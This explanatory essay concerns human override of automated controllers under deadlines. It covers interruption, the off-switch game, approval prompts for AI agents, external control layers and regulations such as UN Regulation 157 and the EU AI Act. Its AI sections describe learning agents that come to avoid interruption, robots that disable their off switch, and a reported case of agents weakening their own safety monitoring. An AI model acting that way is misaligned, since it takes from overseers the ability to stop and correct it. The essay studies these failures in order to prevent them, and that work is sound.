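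There are good arguments for letting people override automated systems. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and computers can fail because of broken hardware, software errors or bad data. At Nagoya in 1994, an autopilot kept counteracting a pilot's attempt to land, which led to a fatal crash. If a machine can lock people out whenever it classifies their commands as wrong, its own errors become much harder to correct.

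Final authority is of little use to someone who is too busy or exhausted to exercise it. William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, pointed out in 1988 that people need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for instructing a machine. Inagaki cites a 1993 experiment in which tired participants became less likely to switch on the automation even when they were supposed to use it.

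Honouring a late override can also make people responsible for events they could not control. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had extremely little time just because they formally had all the authority. This weakens the argument that operators need authority after the cutoff because they are held responsible. An organisation could instead stop holding operators responsible when it stops accepting their commands.

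Inagaki, Moray and Itoh tested both arrangements in a simulated heating plant whose pipes could leak or burst. Thirty computer science students ran it in two modes. In one, the computer gave warnings and advice but acted only on command. In the other, it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. The warnings were right 100, 90 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the group. Inagaki reports in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume that far more accidents happened when the computer had to wait for commands.

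But the students also prevented some needless shutdowns. They managed small leaks more efficiently than the computer, especially when the warnings were reliable. Letting the computer act on its own helped most with severe faults. Trained operators might have done better than students, and nobody was at risk in the simulated flood. Still, the results suggest that neither side should have final authority over every fault.

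Designers can also choose something between obeying and refusing an override. Inagaki and Sheridan describe two ways for a car to stop a driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. The car ignores the driver's steering for a while under hard protection, whereas soft protection stiffens the wheel but lets the driver overcome it with more force. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) reports that hard protection was more effective in preventing collisions, but drivers accepted soft protection more readily.

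A controller could respond to a late override by warning the operator and obeying only if they repeat the command. If it recognises 95 percent of the cases in which a late stop would be dangerous, and 80 percent of operators heed the warning, then refusing the command would prevent 95 percent of the dangerous stops and warning the operator would prevent 76 percent. But when the controller mistakes a safe stop for a dangerous one, a warning still lets the operator insist, which a refusal does not. Repeating the command takes time, so this compromise is impossible when only half a second remains.

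### A rule for deciding

A controller should honour a late override if the expected loss after switching now is lower than the expected loss after continuing. Let *q* be the probability that the controller's action is a mistake, given that someone has tried to override it. *W* is the loss from completing a mistaken action, and *M* is the loss from abandoning a correct one. *K* is the extra loss from changing course at this moment, whether or not the action was a mistake. The controller should then honour the override if:

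*(1 − q)M + K < qW*

This is the same as:

*q > (M + K) ÷ (M + W)*

All the losses are measured from the present moment, so harm that has already happened doesn't count. Lateness doesn't in itself count against the override, but it usually changes the other figures. *K* may grow as the action proceeds, because a half-finished action can be dangerous. *M* may grow as other ways to prevent the harm disappear. *W* shrinks if part of the damage is already done, because switching can no longer prevent that part. After the point of no return, switching prevents nothing and the rule always favours continuing.

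*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also models a penalty for switching. An override is worthwhile in this model only if the person's inclination to intervene exceeds a threshold, which in one special case depends only on the ratio between two switching penalties. Under a deadline, the state of the process matters as well, because a switch that is harmless at one moment can be disastrous two seconds later.

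The rule can account for the objections to late overrides. *K* is higher if other people rely on the commitment, and *q* is lower if some late commands are forged. The incentive to delay is harder to include, because honouring one late override may cause more of them. A stock exchange could often allow a single late cancellation with little loss, but it would lose a good deal if every trader expected the same treatment. Where people learn from what the controller does, the designer has to compare the losses from whole policies, and a strict cutoff may be the better policy even though it gives the wrong result in some cases.

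Engineers can use simulator trials and records of past alarms to set the thresholds for each stage of the action in advance, so that a controller with only milliseconds to decide need not estimate everything on the spot. They can update the thresholds as the evidence improves.

### The reactor at 8 minutes 12 seconds

In the invented reactor, the controller orders a dump at minute 8, and the dump must start by minute 9 to finish before the temperature becomes unsafe. At minute 8.2, the operator cancels the dump because they believe the sensor is faulty. In this example, the valve can close again, so most of the batch can still be saved.

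Suppose that 10 percent of the alarms are false, and that operators cancel the dump in 80 percent of false alarms and 2 percent of real ones. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that this alarm is false is:

*q = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.080 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 0.82*

The operator is therefore probably right, but cancelling outright is still a mistake if missing a real alarm is 50 times as bad as a needless dump. If a needless dump counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.82 from continuing and 0.18 × 50, or about 9, from cancelling. Ignoring any loss from switching, the controller should cancel only if *q* exceeds 50 ÷ 51, or about 98 percent.

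Operators would have to be extremely accurate to reach that figure. If they still cancelled 80 percent of false alarms, they could cancel only about one real alarm in 560, instead of one in 50. The British nuclear inspectors' rule against switching off a safety system that is still needed has a similar effect.

The controller's third option is to close the valve and check a second sensor. From minute 8.2, it can wait at most 48 seconds before it must resume the dump. Suppose the check takes 30 seconds and the second sensor is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the first. The controller resumes the dump unless the second sensor shows a normal temperature.

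| Response | Loss if the alarm is false | Loss if the alarm is real | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the dump | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Cancel outright | 0 | 50 | 9.2 |
| Pause, check and then decide | 0.02 | 1 | 0.20 |

Pausing is by far the best option. The operator's doubt alone does not justify cancelling the dump, but together with a normal reading from the second sensor it reduces the probability of a real alarm to about 0.5 percent. A normal reading would justify cancelling unless the second sensor were wrong more than about 8 percent of the time.

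Pausing has its own risks, such as the valve sticking. In this example, pausing is still better than continuing as long as the chance that the dump fails to restart in time is below about 7 percent. The two sensors might also share a power supply or a design fault, in which case the second adds less information than it seems to.

A pause of the full 48 seconds uses up the safety margin. If the temperature is rising by 3.2°C a minute instead of 3°C, the dump must start by 8 minutes 22.5 seconds, and the controller can pause for only about 10 seconds. The controller should base the length of the pause on the fastest plausible rise and resume the dump automatically when the time is up. If the check cannot finish by then, the controller should not pause.

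Two recent proposals take a similar approach. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends matching a robot's response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the consequences, so minor uncertainty might make it slow down or look again. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), which deals with buildings, power and transport, would let duty engineers pause an algorithm for up to four hours during an immediate safety risk. The operator would have to log the pause, and someone would review it. Both pauses have a limit, but the hours of delay that a city's heating controls can usually tolerate would be too long for the reactor, which needs a decision in less than a minute.

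### When the action is the irreversible harm

The reactor's controller should not readily cancel the dump, because losing a batch is far less harmful than an explosion. A controller should cancel more readily when the action itself would do the irreversible harm. Suppose a controller is about to demolish a building and stops accepting overrides 10 seconds before the blast. A supervisor sees someone at a window and presses stop with 4 seconds left.

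Stopping might delay the work by a day, while continuing might kill someone. Even if wrongly continuing were only 50 times as bad as wrongly stopping, the controller should stop whenever the probability that continuing is a mistake exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. In the reactor, the threshold was 98 percent because the 50-to-1 ratio favoured ignoring the override. The controller should therefore obey even a supervisor who is usually wrong about people at windows, and the 10-second cutoff is justified only if stopping during those seconds is itself dangerous.

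The answer changes again when the first charges explode. Stopping the rest might then leave a damaged building that could fall at any time, so *K* would be very large. The last moment to honour the override is therefore just before the first explosion.

Sometimes both mistakes are irreversible. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed a missile was coming towards them. Firing at an aircraft by mistake would kill its crew, and holding fire against a real missile could kill the soldiers on the ground. When the two losses are similar in size, the controller should honour an override that has more than about a 50 percent chance of being right, so the decision depends mostly on how reliable the person's information is. If the target is an empty building that will still be there tomorrow, waiting does little harm, and the controller should nearly always honour a late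 order to hold fire.

### What good faith adds

A mistaken override does the same physical damage whether it is made in good faith or maliciously. On 20 March 1993, a Boeing 747 was above V1 at Frankfurt when its captain heard a loud bang and aborted the takeoff. He had just seen two buzzards over the runway and believed that they had damaged two engines, but the bang came from one buzzard in one engine. Although he acted in good faith, the aircraft could not stop on the remaining runway, and he steered it onto soft ground to avoid hitting the airport's landing equipment. Van Es uses the case to show how aborts above V1 happen.

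Good faith should therefore affect the action only through *q*, because people trying to prevent harm are more likely to be right than people with other aims. Giving sincere overrides extra weight as well would count the same evidence twice. A few people acting in bad faith make everyone's overrides less informative. In the reactor, suppose that 5 percent of operators want to protect production and cancel every dump. The share of real alarms that operators cancel then rises from 2 to 6.9 percent, and the probability that a cancelled alarm was false falls from 82 to 57 percent.

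A machine can assess good faith only indirectly. It can check who sent the command, whether that person has the authority to send it and whether another instrument supports it. It may also be able to detect what someone intends to do. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a car that infers from more frequent glances at the side mirror that its driver is about to change lanes. But such inferences would reveal only the planned action, not the motive. An operator who wants to save the batch for a bonus presses the same button as one who honestly doubts the sensor.

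The controller could ask for a reason, but people who want to cheat can learn the acceptable answers, and there may be no time to type one. Motives are easier to judge over many cases. If one operator cancels dumps mainly near the end of the month and the alarms often turn out to be real, a manager can investigate. The controller can then give that operator's future commands a different weight, but the finding comes too late for the first one.

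The operator's good faith matters more after the controller has refused the override. The controller should immediately give a sincere operator an explanation that helps with the next decision. "Override refused" would leave the reactor operator to guess the reason, but from "Dump continuing: second sensor also reads high" they can tell why their command failed and that the suspected fault is probably not there. If some other action could still help, the message should include it.

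The controller should record a late override whether or not it obeys. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that systems record who or what was in control, when that changed and what information supported the change. The record should also include when the operator issued the command and when the controller received it, because the difference can show that the operator acted in time but a slow network delivered the command late. Without both times, an investigator might blame the operator for a fault in the system.

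The person's motives also matter when an organisation decides how to treat them afterwards. The Dutch Safety Board called aborts after V1 unsafe in principle but did not fault the first officer who had made one. If operators expect punishment for every late override, some will hesitate when stopping is still the right choice, and others will leave overrides out of their reports. An organisation can treat an operator fairly without pretending that the override was correct. It can thank the operator for reporting a doubtful sensor, explain why the dump had to continue, and repair the sensor before the next batch.

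## What changes when the controller is a learning system or an AI agent?

The controller of the invented reactor follows rules that an engineer wrote, and it works the same way however often operators override it. A learning system adjusts its behaviour according to results, and an override changes those results. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train such systems, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. If the program is rewarded for finishing on time, an interruption that stops it from finishing reduces its reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that such a program may eventually learn to avoid interruptions, even though nobody designed it to do so.

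### How a reward can discourage interruption

Suppose the invented warehouse crane learns how much notice to give before each move. It earns 1 point for every pallet it delivers on time. One move in five would crush goods that the supervisor can see but the crane's sensors can't detect. The supervisor stops all of these moves with 10 seconds' notice, but only one in ten with 2 seconds' notice. The moves that aren't stopped still deliver their pallets on time.

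| Notice | Moves that the supervisor stops | Average reward per move | Average reward if crushing goods costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 seconds | 2 percent | 0.98 | 0.08 |

If the crane is rewarded only for punctuality, it learns to give the short notice, which leaves the supervisor almost no chance to veto. Deducting more than 1 point for each accident makes it learn to give the longer notice instead. But designers can only deduct points for damage they can foresee and measure, and people are most useful as a safeguard against the damage that designers missed. In this case it is safer to fix the notice at 10 seconds in a part of the software that training cannot change.

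Interruptions can distort learning even when the reward is correct. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Outdoor trips therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the people shut it down only to keep it dry.

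Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. If people stop a crane only when it is about to hit something, for example, the remaining data contain no near misses, so a dangerous route looks safe.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong set out to let people interrupt a program repeatedly without teaching it either to avoid interruptions or to seek them. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the program's own behaviour, and not as an event in its surroundings. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. During an interruption, the program follows a policy that the designers chose, such as standing still:

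*Probability of an action = θI × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the learned policy)*

Here *I* is the interruption signal, which is 1 when an operator presses the button, and *θ* is the probability that the program obeys the signal. The learned policy is safely interruptible if, for any interruption signal and any interruption policy, *θ* can be raised towards 1 in some way that still lets the learned policy approach the best policy for a world without interruptions.

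Whether a program has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of how much future reward each action is likely to bring. Both update the table after every step:

*New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action)*

The learning rate, *α*, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. For the last term, Q-learning uses the estimated value of the best available next action, whether or not the program takes it. Sarsa uses the estimated value of the action the program takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

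In the warehouse, suppose carrying a box outside is worth 1 and standing still there is worth 0. If we ignore *γ*, Q-learning always values the trip at 1, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is carrying, even on days when somebody stops the robot. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles at about 0.5. This is below the 0.6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays in while the Q-learning robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. They update its table with an action drawn from its learned policy instead of the forced action, so the interruptions no longer affect its estimates.

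The Q-learning robot averages a reward of 0.5 per trip outdoors, though it could get 0.6 by staying indoors, because it acts as if it will never be interrupted again. Its designers accept the lower reward because they want the boxes brought in.

The proof for these two methods covers finite environments in which the program can reach any situation from any other and keeps trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, to show that even a very capable learner need not resist interruption. They say it is unclear whether all methods can have the property, and give policy search as an open case. Policy search adjusts the policy directly, as does most reinforcement learning for language models.

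The requirement that *θ*, the probability that an interruption takes effect, start below 1 is a stricter limit for anyone with a deadline. It is needed because a program that was always interrupted at the same spot might never explore enough to learn what to do there. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the program may ignore one button press in ten after 100 visits to a situation, and one in a hundred after 10,000 visits. A smaller constant in the schedule reduces these shares, but a button that sometimes fails by design cannot serve as an emergency stop. Designers can avoid the problem by finishing the training first and then adding a fully reliable interruption, but not if the program has to keep learning in use.

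The result also assumes that the designers have specified the task correctly, so it doesn't help if the program pursues the wrong goal. And a program that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare for an interruption, for instance by leaving irreversible steps until last. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to make a program prepare for scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., and suggest that this may need a completely different solution. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that groups of learners pose a harder problem, because each may learn from the others' interruptions as well as its own.

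### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what a program learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes nearly the opposite approach and treats an interruption as useful information. Its model has one person and one robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of the value, *U*, of its planned action.

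| Robot's choice | Person's choice | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the person | None | *U* |
| Announce the action and wait | Allow it | *U* |
| Announce the action and wait | Switch the robot off | 0 |
| Switch itself off | None | 0 |

The robot's incentive to defer is the amount by which waiting beats its best alternative:

*Incentive to defer = expected result of waiting − the larger of (expected U) and 0*

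Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that its action is worth 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always recognises and stops a bad action, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to defer is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative when the person chooses perfectly, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

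A robot that is certain of *U* has no such incentive, because it gains nothing by asking and can expect to do worse if the person might answer wrongly.

### What happens when people make mistakes

To model human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly make the right choice, and that they err more often when less is at stake. The probability that the person allows the action is:

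*P(allow) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U ÷ β))*

A larger *β* means noisier choices. In the example above, the incentive to defer shrinks as *β* grows:

| Noise (*β*) | Person chooses correctly | Value of waiting | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 percent | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 88 percent | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 73 percent | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 62 percent | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 58 percent | 1.8 | −0.2 |

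In the last row, the robot does better by acting without asking. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as they are here, the robot should wait only if the person's chance of judging the action correctly is higher than the chance that the action is good. A robot that is 60 percent sure its action is good should defer to someone who is right 70 percent of the time, but a robot that is 95 percent sure should not defer to someone who is right 90 percent of the time.

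Time pressure tends to make people's choices noisier. American nuclear regulators once assumed, as a rough estimate, that trained operators' error rates were ten times higher early in an accident than later. If a short deadline lowered a supervisor's accuracy from 99 to 90 percent, the robot that is 95 percent sure would switch from waiting to acting. The robot's incentive to defer can therefore vanish in the emergencies for which people want an off switch.

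In the model, slowness does less damage than error. Suppose the person never misjudges the action but fails to answer in time 30 percent of the time, and the robot then goes ahead. Waiting is still worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.8, well above the 2 from acting at once. However, the original game has no deadline, so waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. If the delay reduced it by 3, waiting would be worth only 1.8, slightly less than acting at once.

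### Objections to the off-switch game

Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot applies the same reasoning to a competent adult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the same point from the model, in which a robot has less incentive to allow the shutdown if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

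The reactor's rule for late overrides is based on a similar comparison of probabilities and losses, but engineers set its threshold in advance from records of past alarms. In the off-switch game, the robot relies on its own estimates of the action and of the person, and an error in either could lead it to ignore the override that would have corrected that error.

Making the robot less confident only partly solves the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but achieves less for the person, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better by disabling the off switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself. The model also covers only one decision, whereas a real supervisor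 may interrupt the same system hundreds of times.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

The AI agents in wide use in 2026 are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a program that runs commands. Ordinary software around the model passes each call to the tool. Before a risky call, that software can stop, show the person the planned action and wait for approval. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. Many coding agents work this way, and they usually let the person approve a command once or approve all commands of the same type.

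Waiting indefinitely for permission is cautious, but it can make an agent miss a deadline. Suppose an agent starts at midnight on a report due at 9 a.m. At 2 a.m. it asks permission to overwrite a database table, and the work that depends on the table will take 3 hours. It needs an answer by 6 a.m., but the person wakes at 7. The agent can keep waiting and miss the deadline, treat the lack of an answer as a refusal and finish what it can, or overwrite the table anyway. As with the program that deletes old records, a sleeping person's silence is not evidence that the action is right, so refusal is usually the better default. Asking at midnight, before the person went to bed, would have been better still.

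An approval given at 7 a.m. may also be out of date, because a colleague may have added entries to the table at 6.30. The software should tie each approval to the exact action and data the person saw, and request approval again if either has changed.

Long tasks make timeouts more likely. If an agent needs six approvals and the person has a 90 percent chance of answering each one in time, all six arrive in time in only about 53 percent of tasks (0.9⁶). People whose agents keep stalling have a reason to grant broad permission in advance.

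Frequent prompts also lead to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without reading. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day, of which 3 are dangerous. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take 100 minutes. Someone who hurries might catch half of the dangerous requests and miss 1.5 a day. Now suppose a filter automatically approves most requests and sends only 30 to a person, including 95 percent of the dangerous ones. If the person spends 20 seconds on each, or 10 minutes in total, and catches 90 percent of the dangerous requests they see, about 0.4 a day are missed overall. With these invented figures, fewer dangerous requests are missed with the filter than by the hurried reviewer as long as it sends the person more than about 56 percent of them.

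Developers can also confine the agent to certain folders and websites, where it can do little harm and doesn't need to ask permission. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in October 2025 that this had cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions were caught. A reviewer who sees fewer prompts may still rely too much on the agent's own account of what a command does, as the students did when they followed a wrong recommendation despite having accurate gauges in front of them.

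### Stopping an agent in mid-task

A person watching an agent can usually intervene either by typing a correction or by pressing stop. The model has to interpret a correction and act on it, which it normally does only at its next step. The surrounding software can carry out a stop without relying on the model, so a stop is the better choice when seconds matter or when the model seems to be the problem.

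A stop button that only ends the model's output is a partial override, because actions the model has already started may continue. If it has queued 100 messages on a mail server and the server has sent 40, the other 60 will still go out unless the stop also reaches the server. Long-running commands and any other agents working on the model's behalf will likewise continue unless the stop reaches them.

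A sudden stop can also leave work half done. An agent moving money between two accounts might have withdrawn it from one but not yet deposited it in the other. Databases avoid this by grouping such steps into a transaction, which either completes in full or leaves everything as it was. For actions without this protection, the designer has to plan an orderly stopping sequence, as machine builders do for a saw or a robot arm.

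### Putting the controls outside the agent

Stopping mid-task is harder with robots, because an arm holding a heavy object cannot simply freeze or roll back. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a separate layer of software between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The agent can only propose an action. The layer checks whether the robot may use the capability the action requires in its current surroundings, then allows the action, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. While the robot moves, the layer monitors it and can pause it, stop it, undo the step or hand over control.

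Qin and colleagues tested the design in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. The layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, a robot without the layer always continued unsafely, while a robot with it did so 22.2 percent of the time. Recovery succeeded in 90.7 percent of cases. The layer detected 61.3 percent of the violations that arose during execution. Rival designs that only checked plans in advance detected none of these, though they were equally good at blocking bad actions before they began.

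More time would let the layer look again. If each look independently catches a violation with probability *s*, then *k* looks catch it with probability:

*1 − (1 − s)ᵏ*

With *s* at 0.6, two looks catch 84 percent and three catch 94 percent. A robot that has time for only one look before a collision doesn't get those extra chances. These figures also assume that the looks are independent, which they may not be, since a camera that misses a person behind a shelf will probably miss them again a moment later. In the experiment, detection was only 1.3 percentage points above the 60 percent that Qin and colleagues predicted for single looks.

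Qin and colleagues also simulated the human approvals. Their experiment therefore tests whether the software refers the right actions to a person, but not whether a real person would answer before the deadline, understand the request or still read the prompts after the first 200. Their proof that no command can bypass the layer depends on the agent having only one route to the machine, so it would no longer hold if an engineer later added another for convenience.

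### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping future systems under human control. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and Microsoft is seeking feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

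A deadline puts the requirement to fail under particular strain, because breaking a rule may be the only way to finish on time. Suppose a model earns 1 for finishing and 0 for failing honestly. If it breaks a rule to finish, its trainers notice with probability *d* and then give it a penalty of *x* instead of the reward. Breaking the rule earns less on average than failing only if:

*x > (1 − d) ÷ d*

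A penalty above 1 is enough if the trainers notice half of the violations, but it has to exceed 9 if they notice only one in ten. For the written rule to work, training therefore has to detect violations and avoid treating an honest failure as the worst result. Microsoft could also reward the model for reporting early that it cannot finish within the rules, which would give people more time to find another way.

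In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. That month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes his proposed brake, which would "always" let someone with the authority halt a model, even partway through a task. Nadella compares models to powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. He wants companies to limit what a model can reach and do by using controls outside the model, much as Qin and colleagues do with robots.

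The draft code depends on how the model behaves, while Nadella's brake is meant to work even if the model misbehaves. A company can use both, since a model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop in an orderly way, and an external brake covers cases where training has failed. But "always" is a hard standard to meet when a system has a deadline. A person can pause a report-writing agent at almost any moment, but if an agent is balancing a power grid, something else has to take over before the pause is safe. Constantin reports that Nadella also wants companies to test whole systems continually, including against failures and attacks. A test of the brake would have to include pressing it halfway through a real task, then checking what the tools and other agents do next and what happens to the unfinished work.

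## What do laws and standards require, and who is answerable?

Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake are voluntary. A binding rule can require that an override exist, that it work within a stated time, or that people be able to use it. A stop button that halts a machine in a tenth of a second meets the first two requirements but is of little use to an operator who cannot tell that something is wrong.

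### When a car asks its driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail how a car must hand control back to its driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. SAE would class them as level 3. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand. Before a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, or for a fault, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

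The system keeps driving after it demands that the driver take over. It must step up its warnings within 4 seconds, normally adding one the driver can feel. The car must also suspend films and other distractions on its own displays as soon as the demand begins. The rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand, although holding a device was among the largest causes of delay in the takeover experiments.

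If the driver does not respond to the demand, the car stops itself, but it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before it begins. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on, and stop in the safest place it can reach. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. A similar design, in which the car keeps control until the driver takes it, did best in Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison.

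At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. Unless it slows down earlier, the demand for a known exit therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

The system must brake for a blocked lane by itself, whether or not the driver has responded, so the 10 seconds are not time for avoiding an obstacle. A system with a top speed of 130 km/h must be able to detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about 4 seconds at that speed.

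A sleeping driver can go unnoticed for longer. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver, and must issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. If each step takes the full time and the car then waits the minimum of 10 seconds, it begins to stop 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep. At 130 km/h, it has travelled nearly 2 kilometres by then.

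### When a car may resist its driver

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time. The detailed paragraphs qualify this:

| What the driver does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steers with enough force for long enough | Overrides the steering, and normally switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brakes harder than the system | Overrides the speed control; switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel |
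| Accelerates | May override the speed control, depending on the design |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand | Switches the system off if it confirms that the driver is attentive |
| Uses the off switch | Switches the system off, with protection against accidental use |

A driver who brakes firmly without holding the wheel slows the car, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand.

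A driver who does not respond in the first 10 seconds can still take over while the car is stopping itself, because the regulation sets no cutoff during that time. Stopping from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds.

The car may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. "Imminent" means that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent the crash. For example, if the driver swerves towards a passing motorcycle, the car may stiffen the steering wheel or ignore it. These are the soft and hard protection that Inagaki and Sheridan describe. The regulation does not let the car ignore a driver merely for responding late or choosing a different route.

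During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk of collision has passed. After a severe failure, it may handle overrides differently, but the manufacturer must declare how, and independent assessors must check that the driver can still take control safely.

The car must log each time it weakens a driver's input. The log's clock only has to be accurate to within 1 second. That is coarse for a crash like the one in Tempe, where the operator looked up, heard an alert and began to steer in about the last second. When several events share a timestamp, the log must record their order, so investigators could tell whether the driver acted before the car did, but not always by how much.

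### The regulation adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that one of the two texts, a draft known as Regulation 185, will become binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That fits the January 2027 start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

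The rules divide automated driving features into two classes. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that ADSF-1 features need a fallback user who can resume control on request, and that the system must check this person's readiness before the transfer. ADSF-2 features work without a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal to clarify that features in both classes must aim to stop in a safe and legal place when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

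A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describes rules that rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and monitoring on the road. A manufacturer will presumably have to justify the time it gives a fallback user to take over. This approach suits a regulation that covers many kinds of vehicle, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the time is long enough.

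Several details of the transfer are still under negotiation. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists:

- If the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system must end the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place.
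- The system must give up control gradually as the user takes over, and may increase its control again if the car becomes unsafe.
- The car must suspend the films and games it provides when the handover begins.
- If there is too little time for a handover, the system must not attempt one.

The new text is less explicit in this respect than the older Regulation 157, which suspends such entertainment. It does not follow from the amendments that a car could legally switch off with nobody driving, because the manufacturer still has to show that the whole system is safe. A guidance document that may settle some of the questions could come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

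Britain has also suggested considering rules for cars that expect remote help but do not get it, as happened to Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general requirement that people be able to use an override. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run electricity networks. Companies must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

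- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The last point allows for systems that are dangerous to switch off abruptly. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

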